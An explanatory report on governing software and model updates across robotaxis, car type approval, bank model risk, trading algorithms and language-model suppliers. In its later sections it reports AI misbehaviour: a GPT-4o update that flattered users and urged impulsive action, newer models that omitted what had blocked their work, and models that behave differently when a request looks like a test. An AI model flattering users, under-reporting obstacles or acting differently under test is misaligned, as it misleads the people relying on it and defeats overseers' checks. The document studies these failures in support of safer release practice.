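By then, Avride considered the fault long fixed. Between 5 January and 26 March, it had released three updates that restricted sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the software detected a possible conflict. The last update had reached every vehicle by 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened and 108 days before the decision that there had been a defect to report. Avride's engineers evidently knew that lane changes needed improvement, but they seem to have had no review that treated the crashes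 as one fault, rather than as separate events, until NHTSA asked.

Avride's second remedy, an update of 14 July, warns the operator of a possible collision. It had reached 60% of the fleet by 8 August, and Avride aimed to finish by the end of the month. Tesla, by comparison, had corrected nearly all of its 218,868 cars in about three weeks. Avride may have staged its release deliberately, which would be sensible for a change to how operators are warned.

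The recall covers only the sideways manoeuvres, although NHTSA was also investigating cars that failed to slow for vehicles ahead and cars that hit stationary objects. The documents also differ on which software was faulty. Avride's report covers all versions before the July release, whereas NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), refers to versions before the 5 January release. If the letter is right, Avride's first update solved the problem and the next two were refinements, but Avride's report suggests that the fault may have persisted through several attempts to remove it.

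### Federal rules in preparation

On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it would write performance requirements for automated driving systems (ADS). It planned to start with a request for public comment in October 2026. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials want to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency intends to define "behavioral competencies" (skills that an automated car must have) and a test for each.

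Federal law requires such tests to be objective, so that a manufacturer can establish for itself whether its vehicle passes. That suits self-certification but works less well for software that changes every few weeks. A published set of tests is a regression suite that every developer can study, and a new version may pass all of it while doing worse on roads the tests don't cover. NHTSA is also researching more independent ways to check a car. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) describes test tracks that mix real and virtual objects, and a trip recorder that does not rely on the manufacturer's data.

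Most of NHTSA's other recent proposals remove requirements that assume a human driver, such as a brake pedal in a car that no human can drive. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) describes one on lighting for automated vehicles, announced on 23 October 2026. None of these proposals would require a company to show NHTSA an update before releasing it. In June, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme that the Biden administration had proposed. Covington reports that companies had shown little interest in joining and that safety groups thought a voluntary scheme too weak.

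NHTSA has more control over vehicles that do not meet the existing standards, because it can attach conditions when it exempts them. Since June 2025, it has used conditions that can change over time. A company might begin with a small, slow service in one district and ask NHTSA for wider permission as its software improves. This resembles a staged rollout in which the regulator decides some of the steps. A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals and meets the standards needs no exemption, so this process does not apply to it. Bode (2026) reports that Zoox obtained an exemption in the summer of 2026 and that NHTSA is investigating Tesla, which put its Cybercab into service without going through the exemption process.

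Congress is considering a stronger requirement. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, introduced in the House of Representatives in February, would require a safety case for each version of an automated driving system (ADS). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It would have to state the manufacturer's acceptance criteria and explain how the system handles a range of conditions, including school buses, emergency vehicles and traffic law. NHTSA would have to issue a rule requiring this by 30 September 2027.

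The bill's effect on updates would depend largely on the meaning of "each ADS version", which the bill as introduced does not define. If every release counts as a version, a company would have to revisit its safety case each time it retrains a model, which would be valuable. If only a new generation of the system counts, the company could release hundreds of updates under a single safety case. The bill also does not require the safety case to compare the new version with the previous one or to include a plan for releasing or withdrawing an update.

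The manufacturer would keep the safety case and give it to NHTSA on request. At a hearing on the draft, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that companies would not have to submit safety cases routinely, according to Smart Cities Dive. The requirement would still have some effect, because a company would have to write its safety case before a crash and could not easily change the criteria afterwards. The bill was still a proposal at mid-year, and its details may change, as a committee member has offered a replacement text, U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026).

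### California

States decide who may operate on their roads, and California uses this power more than most. A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test automated cars or offer them to the public, and another from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

A DMV permit describes the conditions in which the cars may drive, including the areas, types of road and speeds. A company must apply to amend it before a change takes the cars outside those conditions. The state therefore learns of a software change in advance mainly when the change materially alters what the permit describes. For example, an update that lets cars use freeways for the first time needs approval, but a retrained model that merges differently on roads the permit already covers generally would not, even though it might carry more risk.

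The DMV can act faster than a federal recall because it can suspend or restrict the permit. In October 2023, it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The manufacturer must pass these notices on to the DMV, which gives the state some information about near misses that federal crash reports lack.

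### UN Regulation 156

Under the United Nations agreement that most of Europe, Japan and many other countries have joined, an authority tests an example of a vehicle and approves the type. The manufacturer must then build every car of that type to match. An over-the-air update can change a car after it has been sold so that it no longer matches the approved type. Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, addresses this problem, and the European Union (EU) applies it to all new cars.

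An update passes through these steps:

1. Before any updates, an authority audits the manufacturer's software update management system, the procedures by which it plans, records and protects updates. A certificate lasts up to three years.
2. For each update, the manufacturer identifies the vehicles that will receive it and confirms that it is compatible with the software and hardware they have.
3. The manufacturer assesses whether the update affects any system that an authority has approved, such as brakes or steering, and whether it affects safety in other ways. It keeps a record of its reasoning.
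4. If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer takes it to the authority, which can extend the approval or ask for new tests. If not, the manufacturer can release it.
5. The car tells its user what the update is for and whether it has succeeded. If installing it while driving would be unsafe, the car must prevent this.

An identification number links each approved system to its software, so that an inspector can read the number from a car and check that the software is the approved version.

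The regulation also requires a car to restore the previous software version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway. Entering a safe state might mean that the car cannot be driven. This requirement is narrower than the rollback described earlier, because it does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse.

Step 3 has a similar limit, because the manufacturer makes the assessment and can consider only effects that it foresees or finds in its tests. An authority would expect to hear about a deliberate change to the brakes, but it might not hear about an accidental one, because nobody would know there was anything to submit. Volvo has to follow Regulation 156 in Europe, but in 2025 it still had to recall cars because an update could leave some of its hybrids without brakes. Tesla might likewise have judged that version 2026.8.6 had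 no effect on the rear camera.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

Regulation 156 governs how a manufacturer handles updates, while a new UN regulation covers how well an ADS drives. The UN's vehicle forum adopted this regulation on 24 June 2026, together with a global technical regulation for countries such as the United States that do not use UN type approval. After the usual waiting period, the UN regulation would enter into force in early 2027, and each country that applies it could then approve vehicles under it.

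According to NHTSA's summary, the draft global regulation requires the system to be able to perform the whole driving task. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, a valid safety case and evidence that its test methods are sound, and must monitor its vehicles after they go into service. Under type approval, an authority examines this evidence before the public uses the system. The proposed US bill would also require a safety case but would let the manufacturer judge whether it is good enough.

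The United States, China and the EU all voted for the global regulation. Covington points out that the vote does not make it US law, since NHTSA would first have to write its own rule. Under the agreement, a country that votes in favour must consider adopting the text but may decide not to.

### Quick corrections or a check beforehand

Tesla's camera recall is good evidence for the American system. The company sent out a correction the day after it found the fault. If an authority had needed two weeks to approve the correction, owners of more than 200,000 cars would have had an unreliable rear view for two more weeks.

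Nobody outside Avride had to judge how its recalled software changed lanes before its cars carried passengers, and NHTSA investigated only after 16 crashes. A closed-track test with a car alongside might have revealed the problem. Unlike the passengers, the drivers whom Avride's cars hit had no choice about being exposed to the software.

Whether reviewing updates before release protects people better depends partly on how long the review takes and how often it catches a bad update. Suppose two of a company's updates each correct a fault that injures one person a week, and another introduces a fault that will injure ten people before the company removes it. A review that holds every update for six weeks adds 12 injuries while people wait for the two corrections, and prevents at most ten. A two-week review adds four, so on average it prevents more injuries than it adds if it has more than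 a 40% chance of catching the bad update. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for driving software.

Type approval need not delay every correction, because Regulation 156 lets a manufacturer release an update that does not affect an approval. This exception makes the system workable, but it also lets unnoticed regressions through. Regulators under either system could treat updates differently depending on what the updates change. An update that only switches off a function or adds a restriction, as Avride's did to lane changes, is a good candidate for immediate release with a review afterwards, although even a restriction can cause trouble if it leaves a car stopped in traffic. There is less reason to skip the review before release for a retrained planner that will drive everywhere the old one did, and drivers can usually wait two weeks for that update.

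## Banks and trading firms: what supervisors require

A US bank can usually replace a credit or fraud model without asking a regulator. Examiners look at the change later, when they visit and ask how the bank tests and monitors its models. This work, called model risk management, means working out how each model could be wrong or misused, how much that would cost, and who in the bank can restrict or withdraw it. Stricter rules apply to changes in trading algorithms and in the models that European banks use to calculate their capital.

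### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, three US agencies issued new guidance on model risk: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes testing as a check that a model performs as intended, for example on borrowers or periods that the developers did not use to build it. Validation is a critical assessment of the model's design, reliability and limits, and includes comparing its outputs with what later happened. The people who challenge a model need relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The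 bank then monitors the model in use and considers adjusting or rebuilding it if performance worsens. The effort should match the model's materiality, which depends on how much business relies on it and what the bank uses it for.

Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start using a model earlier. The agencies then advise the bank to tell users about the model's limitations and to choose suitable controls, such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance does not mention shadow mode or rollback, and restricted use is the closest it comes to a canary release.

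The agencies also say little about updates, mentioning the frequency and scope of changes only as one of several factors that affect when and how a bank validates a model. SR 11-7, by contrast, called for banks to validate material changes and to test both the original and the adjusted model against actual outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, the bank was to expect more work before switching to it. SR 26-2 does not include this comparison.

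Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo, sets out other differences.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice, such as linking their pay to the quality of their validations | Enough independence to be objective |
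| Models from suppliers | Evidence from the supplier, independent validation and a plan for losing the supplier | Understand, validate and monitor the model; no explicit call for a contingency plan |
| Size of bank | No threshold at the OCC or Federal Reserve, generally $1 billion in assets at the FDIC | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Departing from the guidance | Supervisors' response unclear | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

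SR 26-2 is not enforceable, but the agencies can still act against legal breaches or unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. An examiner who finds that a bank released an update without validating it would therefore have to show such a breach or practice, not just a departure from the guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

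The new definition of a model excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Faults in such software can do as much damage as bad model weights. In 2022, for example, a coding error caused the credit bureau Equifax to send lenders wrong scores.

Generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, are also outside the scope of SR 26-2. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and tell banks to manage them under their general risk management. In April, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. In September, they asked for comments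 on separate proposed guidance about risks from suppliers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

On 4 November, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess banks' AI. The title is the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework concentrates on the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, and suggests classifying them by the harm they could do instead of by how advanced they are. A simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

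Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under the framework, a bank may reassess a system after a material change, and may test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and recover. Monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. These provisions all use the word "may", and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

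### Champion and challenger in lending

Many lenders release credit models in stages, even though no US rule requires it. The bank's software randomly assigns each application to the current model (the "champion") or the new one (the "challenger"), perhaps in a 90/10 split, and the bank acts on the assigned model's decision. Both models score every application, so the bank can also see where they disagree. If the challenger meets the bank's criteria, the bank raises its share in steps until it becomes the new champion. The bank can keep assigning a few per cent of applications to the old model for a while as a control group.

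The main drawback is the time a trial takes. Suppose 5% of the champion's loans default, and the bank wants to detect a challenger whose rate is 6%. With a tenth of applications going to the challenger, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about 3,500 of the challenger's loans. A bank that receives 10,000 applications a month and approves 60% of them would make 600 such loans a month, so it would need about six months to make enough loans and perhaps another year to see the defaults. If the challenger's default rate is 6%, the trial would cause about 35 extra defaults, compared with about 350 if the bank had used the challenger for all applications over the same six months.

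Few lenders will wait 18 months to choose a model, so many decide based on missed payments in the first few months. This shortcut works only if early missed payments predict default equally well for both models' borrowers. If a challenger model approves more people with irregular incomes, many of its borrowers could pay late but few default, and the bank might reject a good model.

Before the live trial, people who did not build the challenger should check it. They can recalculate its results from the original data, look for test borrowers who also appear in the training data, and confirm that the installed software gives the same scores as the version the developers tested. SR 26-2 says that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on the validators' place in the organisation. A small bank can therefore use a colleague from another team. But a colleague who reports to the manager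 waiting for the launch will find it hard to reject the model, which is presumably why the 2011 guidance covered independence in such detail.

### Fair lending and refusal notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits US lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and certain other characteristics. Applicants scored by a new model in a 10% trial have the same protection as those scored by the existing model, known as the champion.

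Random assignment does not in itself conflict with the Act. Two identical applicants may get different answers, but the difference is due to chance rather than a protected characteristic. Assigning the challenger model to particular branches or postcodes is riskier, because neighbourhoods differ in their racial make-up and a stricter model could mainly affect one racial group.

The bank should compare approval rates between groups for each version, but this is difficult. US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race except for certain loans, such as mortgages, so for other loans they have to estimate it from names and addresses. Trial samples are also small. If the challenger scores 1,000 people in a month and 100 belong to a minority group, a 60% approval rate for that group has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

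Lawyers disagree about whether a lender breaks the law if a neutral model unintentionally produces unequal results. Since 2025, federal agencies have retreated from cases based only on unequal results, but state laws can still support such cases. A bank that stopped checking for unequal results would also lose a good way to notice that an update has harmed a class of applicants.

A lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons must be the ones that actually led to the refusal. Lenders often use software that converts a model's most influential inputs into standard phrases, and an update can make those phrases wrong. If a challenger model uses bank-account data but the phrases cover only credit reports, an applicant refused for irregular income might be told that her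 card balances were too high and spend a year paying them down needlessly. The bank has to test the phrases together with the model and, in a rollback, restore the phrases that match the earlier model.

### Limits on new trading algorithms

The EU has the binding rule that comes closest to requiring a staged rollout. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which traders call RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must test outside its live trading environment that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. Someone designated by senior management must then authorise the release.

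Before deployment, the firm must also set limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it uses. Better Regulation's *Article 8 Controlled deployment of algorithms* reproduces the rule as the United Kingdom kept it after leaving the EU.

A firm might let a new version trade the shares of ten companies on one exchange, with orders of at most €20,000 and a total position of at most €500,000. If all ten shares fell by 5% while it held the maximum, it would lose €25,000. The firm might also limit the number of orders, because an algorithm that keeps buying slightly too high and selling slightly too low can lose money even while its position stays small. If it lost 0.1% on each order, it would lose €20,000 over 1,000 orders of €20,000. After a good week, the firm could add more companies'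 shares and a second exchange.

RTS 6 lets each firm choose the figures, so a careless firm could set limits too high to protect anybody. It sets no timetable for raising the limits and does not require the firm to compare the new version with the old. Article 8 refers to the deployment of an algorithm and does not mention updates, so a firm could argue that a retrained version can keep the old limits, although a cautious firm would lower them again.

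A designated person must review every material change before it goes live, and the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Smaller changes can escape full testing. In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), addressed this gap in a briefing for national supervisors. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II*, ESMA wants firms to manage the risk that a series of small changes adds up to an untested material change in a model's output. This is much the same problem as bio-creep in medical models, and a firm can use the same remedy of comparing each version with the last one it fully tested. The briefing is not binding, as Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* points out, and RTS 6 does not mention AI.

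RTS 6 also requires a kill function that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. The function does not restore the previous version of the algorithm.

The US equivalent is the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size looks wrong. The broker must control these checks itself, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year. Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle charges under this rule after its failed update in 2012.

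The market access rule applies to every order, whichever version of an algorithm sent it, so it offers protection even against unsuspected faults. But it does not require tighter limits for a new version. A broker that trades billions of dollars a day needs high limits for its ordinary business, and a faulty update can lose a lot of money before reaching them. A firm that trades in both the US and the EU would do well to apply the EU's limits on individual algorithms in both places.

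### When a capital model needs permission to change

Banks must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. The minimum is a percentage of their loans and other exposures, weighted by risk. Some European banks calculate these weights with their own models, so a bank could save money with an update that makes its loans look safer. EU law therefore requires banks to get permission for material changes to these models. For credit-risk models, a 2014 regulation defines materiality partly by numerical thresholds.

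| Reduction in risk-weighted exposures | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5% of the bank's total for credit risk, or at least 15% of the part the model covers | Get permission before using the new version |
| At least 5% of the part the model covers, but below the thresholds for permission | Notify the supervisor at least two months before |
| Smaller | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

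Some changes, such as certain changes to how a bank defines default, need permission or advance notice whatever their size. A bank may not split a material change into smaller ones to avoid the thresholds. An application for permission must include an independent validation and the version numbers of the current and previous models. The European Banking Authority has since proposed revising the regulation.

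Suppose a new version of a risk model reduces a bank's risk-weighted exposures by 1.5%, from €100 billion to €98.5 billion. At a basic requirement of 8%, the bank needs €120 million less capital. A supervisor has good reason to check this change, but it doesn't show whether the new version is better. An update could leave the total unchanged and still misjudge the risk of thousands of small businesses.

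The thresholds can also complicate a rollback. If an update raises the exposures a model covers by 20%, rolling it back lowers them by almost 17%, which is above the 15% threshold. A bank could therefore need permission to withdraw an update that it introduced with only a notice. Approval can take many months, so the bank should ask beforehand how its supervisor would treat a rollback.

### Model risk in Britain and digital resilience in the EU

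The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, set out its principles for managing model risk in a supervisory statement, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, but it covers all their models, including those that use AI. Its five principles concern identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce risk when a model performs badly. These measures include restricting the model's use or adjusting its results by hand.

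SS1/23 is no more specific than SR 26-2 about how to release an update, but British banks have more reason to follow it. The PRA expects each bank to assess itself against the principles and make a named senior manager responsible for the work. The US agencies have promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all software changes in a controlled way. A technical standard under the Act adds that the people who approve a change must be independent of those who request or implement it. Companies must also identify fallback procedures, including how to abort a change or recover if implementation fails. Emergency changes need a documented assessment and approval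 afterwards.

Of these financial rules, DORA's comes closest to requiring a rollback plan, and it makes no exception for generative AI. But it is mainly about whether systems stay secure and available. If a new credit model installs correctly and responds quickly, a bank could reasonably say that it implemented the change successfully, even if the model rejects the wrong applicants. A careful bank would also list poor decisions by the model among the events that trigger its fallback procedure.

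### Principles or a release standard

A single set of release rules would suit banks poorly. A bank may need to change its fraud model within hours when criminals find a new method, but a mortgage model can wait for a year of evidence. SR 11-7 applied the same yearly review to both, which was too slow for the fraud model and may have been unnecessary for some other models. Under SR 26-2, a bank can assign its validators to the models whose mistakes would do the most harm. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has said banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technologies.

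Supporters can also argue that generative AI is changing too quickly for a fixed standard. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* takes this view and adds that other laws still govern what banks do with the outputs. But the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations, according to Tolomia (2026) in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use for smaller banks, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

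Suppose a bank uses a language model to estimate applicants' income from their bank statements, and then rewrites the prompt. Fair-lending law applies to the result, and the bank must still give accurate reasons for refusals. Examiners can ask about the change, but no US guidance sets out how the bank should compare the new prompt with the old one, how many applicants should get it first, or what should make the bank halt the rollout. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that banks have to sort out many of their concerns about AI for themselves. A cautious bank will test and stage the change well, but a bank in a hurry can skip those steps, and an examiner may have little to object to until applicants have been harmed.

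The US agencies' recent policies also make it harder in general for examiners to criticize banks. The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has asked the agencies to drop these policies, saying they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

The objection that technology changes too fast applies less to rules about releasing a model than to rules about building one. Article 8 of RTS 6 has applied since 2018, through several generations of trading software, because it specifies what a firm must limit and lets the firm set the amounts. US agencies could write an equally short rule for AI that makes or shapes decisions about customers. Before an update, a bank would have to record how the new version compared with the old one, what share of customers would get it first, and what result would make the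 bank stop. Some banks would choose lax figures, as some trading firms surely do, but examiners could hold them to what they wrote.

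## When the supplier of a general-purpose model changes it

Suppose a hospital buys software that drafts discharge summaries by sending patients' notes to a language model run by another company. The hospital tests the product before adopting it, but the software maker, the model's supplier and sometimes a cloud company in between can each change what the product writes. A bank that sends its requests straight to the supplier depends on fewer companies but has no more control over the model. The supplier decides when to release a new version and when to retire the old one, and a customer can't roll back to a model that nobody offers any more.

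Keeping old models available is expensive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. It keeps the weights of its publicly released models after retiring them, but customers can no longer use the retired models. Anthropic also says that it has announced the retirement of most of its models about a year after releasing them. A hospital may therefore have to replace the model in a product about once a year, even if the product doesn't need improving.

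### Pinned versions and notice periods

A customer's first defence is to pin a version by specifying a dated model in its software, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, instead of a general name that the supplier can reassign to newer weights. The customer then keeps using the same weights until it chooses to switch or the supplier shuts that version down.

How long that lasts depends on the supplier's terms. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but warns that preview models may get only about two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten these periods. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* provides for at least 60 days' notice, down from at least six months in the late-2024 version.

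Customers can't fully rely on the stated minimum notice period either. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027. Both models appear to qualify for six months' notice, which GPT-5 received. OpenAI's public list gives no reason for the shorter period.

The end date also depends on where the customer bought access. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. It gave organisations a little longer to use the model in their customised chatbots. The dates for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, come from *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a service that tracks such notices.

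| Where a customer used GPT-4o | Scheduled end |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| Azure, standard deployments | 31 March 2026, with automatic upgrades from 9 March |
| Custom chatbots in ChatGPT's business, enterprise and education plans | 3 April 2026 |
| Azure, other deployments | 1 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's own interface for software developers (API) | 14 January 2027 |

If a customer does nothing before an automatic upgrade, a different model starts answering its requests. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail. A failure is more disruptive than an automatic upgrade, but it is arguably safer for a hospital with a manual fallback, because staff notice it at once.

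Sixty days is a short time to test a medical product. In the earlier example, a silent trial needed 100 days to find 400 patients with the disease. The customer also needs time for a possible rollback. If it tests for 55 of the 60 days, it has only five days of live use to discover a fault and roll back.

Customers can gain time by starting to test a replacement before the notice arrives. Anthropic lists an earliest possible retirement date for each active model. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date was 15 October 2026, so anyone still using it should already be testing.

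When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions that customers have made by training the model further on their own examples. From 6 January 2027, existing customers will no longer be able to create new fine-tuned models through its self-service platform. A bank with a fine-tuned GPT-4o would lose it on 14 January and could not use that platform to rebuild it on a newer model. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

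A replacement model may not accept the old model's settings. Many developers set a model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero to get steadier answers. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now return an error. Anthropic suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead, so the customer has a new prompt to test as well as a new model.

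### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

A supplier's own tests can miss a serious change in behaviour, as happened with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI published two accounts of it, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some of them for deeply personal advice.

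OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the signal based on user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

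Offline evaluations of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, a live comparison with the old version, and they seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process.

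Expert staff also talk to each version before launch. Some said this one felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed this unease against good figures and chose to launch.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because one of its measures was the same kind of rating the training had rewarded. If people enjoy flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also get good ratings in the test. A larger test would have made this misleading result more precise without correcting it. OpenAI said in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

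The full release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored it over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to do while keeping the service stable. The recovery was quick, but the update had gone from a small test to all users in about a day, so monitoring over the weekend could no longer limit how many people were exposed.

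OpenAI said afterwards that concerns about behaviour could now block a launch even without precise measurements and even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had done neither for this update because it expected the change to be minor. A hospital whose staff used ChatGPT received no warning and could not keep the old version. Software pinned to a dated version in the API should have been unaffected, since OpenAI describes the update as a change to ChatGPT.

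### Faults beneath an unchanged version

Pinning keeps a model's weights the same, but the software and hardware that run them can still change. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse, although customers were still requesting the same versions. The details below come from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and snowan's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report.

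| Fault | Effect | Models and period |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| Misconfigured servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
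| Compiler fault | The step that picks out the likeliest next words sometimes returned the wrong ones | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

The 16% figure understates what some customers experienced. Routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong servers, later ones tended to go there too. One hospital could have received many bad answers while another received none.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users reported. In *Anthropic*, Willison quotes part of the company's explanation, that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that marks only the final answer would miss those mistakes. The routing error was also rare at first. If Anthropic had sent 1,000 test questions through the live service, only about eight would have reached the wrong servers. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations. The faults also produced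 different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed contradictory.

Releasing changes gradually offers little protection against a fault like this, because a slight worsening in 0.8% of answers looks like ordinary variation. The routing error went largely unnoticed until 29 August, when a load-balancing change increased the number of misrouted requests. A team releasing that change would probably have been watching for overloaded servers rather than worse answers. Anthropic deployed its fixes between 2 and 18 September and promised more sensitive evaluations to run continuously on the live service.

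Seven months later, the company had to explain another decline, this time in its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three product changes made in March and April 2026. One was meant to clear old reasoning from an idle session once, but a bug cleared it at every turn from then on, so Claude continued without a record of why it was doing things. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff.

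Another change was an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing showed no regression, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. It now promises to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to roll out gradually any change that might make the model less capable. Customers who used the model through the API were unaffected, which is a reason for customers to build on the API and control the surrounding prompts themselves.

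### The customer's own tests

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. In a hospital, such a model could write a discharge summary that looks complete but doesn't mention that the model could not open the latest blood results.

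The hospital can check for such changes with its own regression suite. It might collect 200 sets of de-identified notes and check whether each summary lists the patient's allergies and says when a document is missing. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models before switching. The hospital should also rerun the suite on its pinned version. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, describes a proposal to do this every night to catch unexpected changes by the supplier.

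Nightly tests would catch a model that had become generally worse, but they could easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, a 200-case test has a 20% chance of missing it on a given night. Answers also vary from run to run, so the hospital has to repeat each case to learn how much variation is normal. Clinicians can't grade 200 summaries every night, and a second language model used to grade them may itself change. Models may also behave differently when a request looks like a test, which makes test results a weaker guide to real use.

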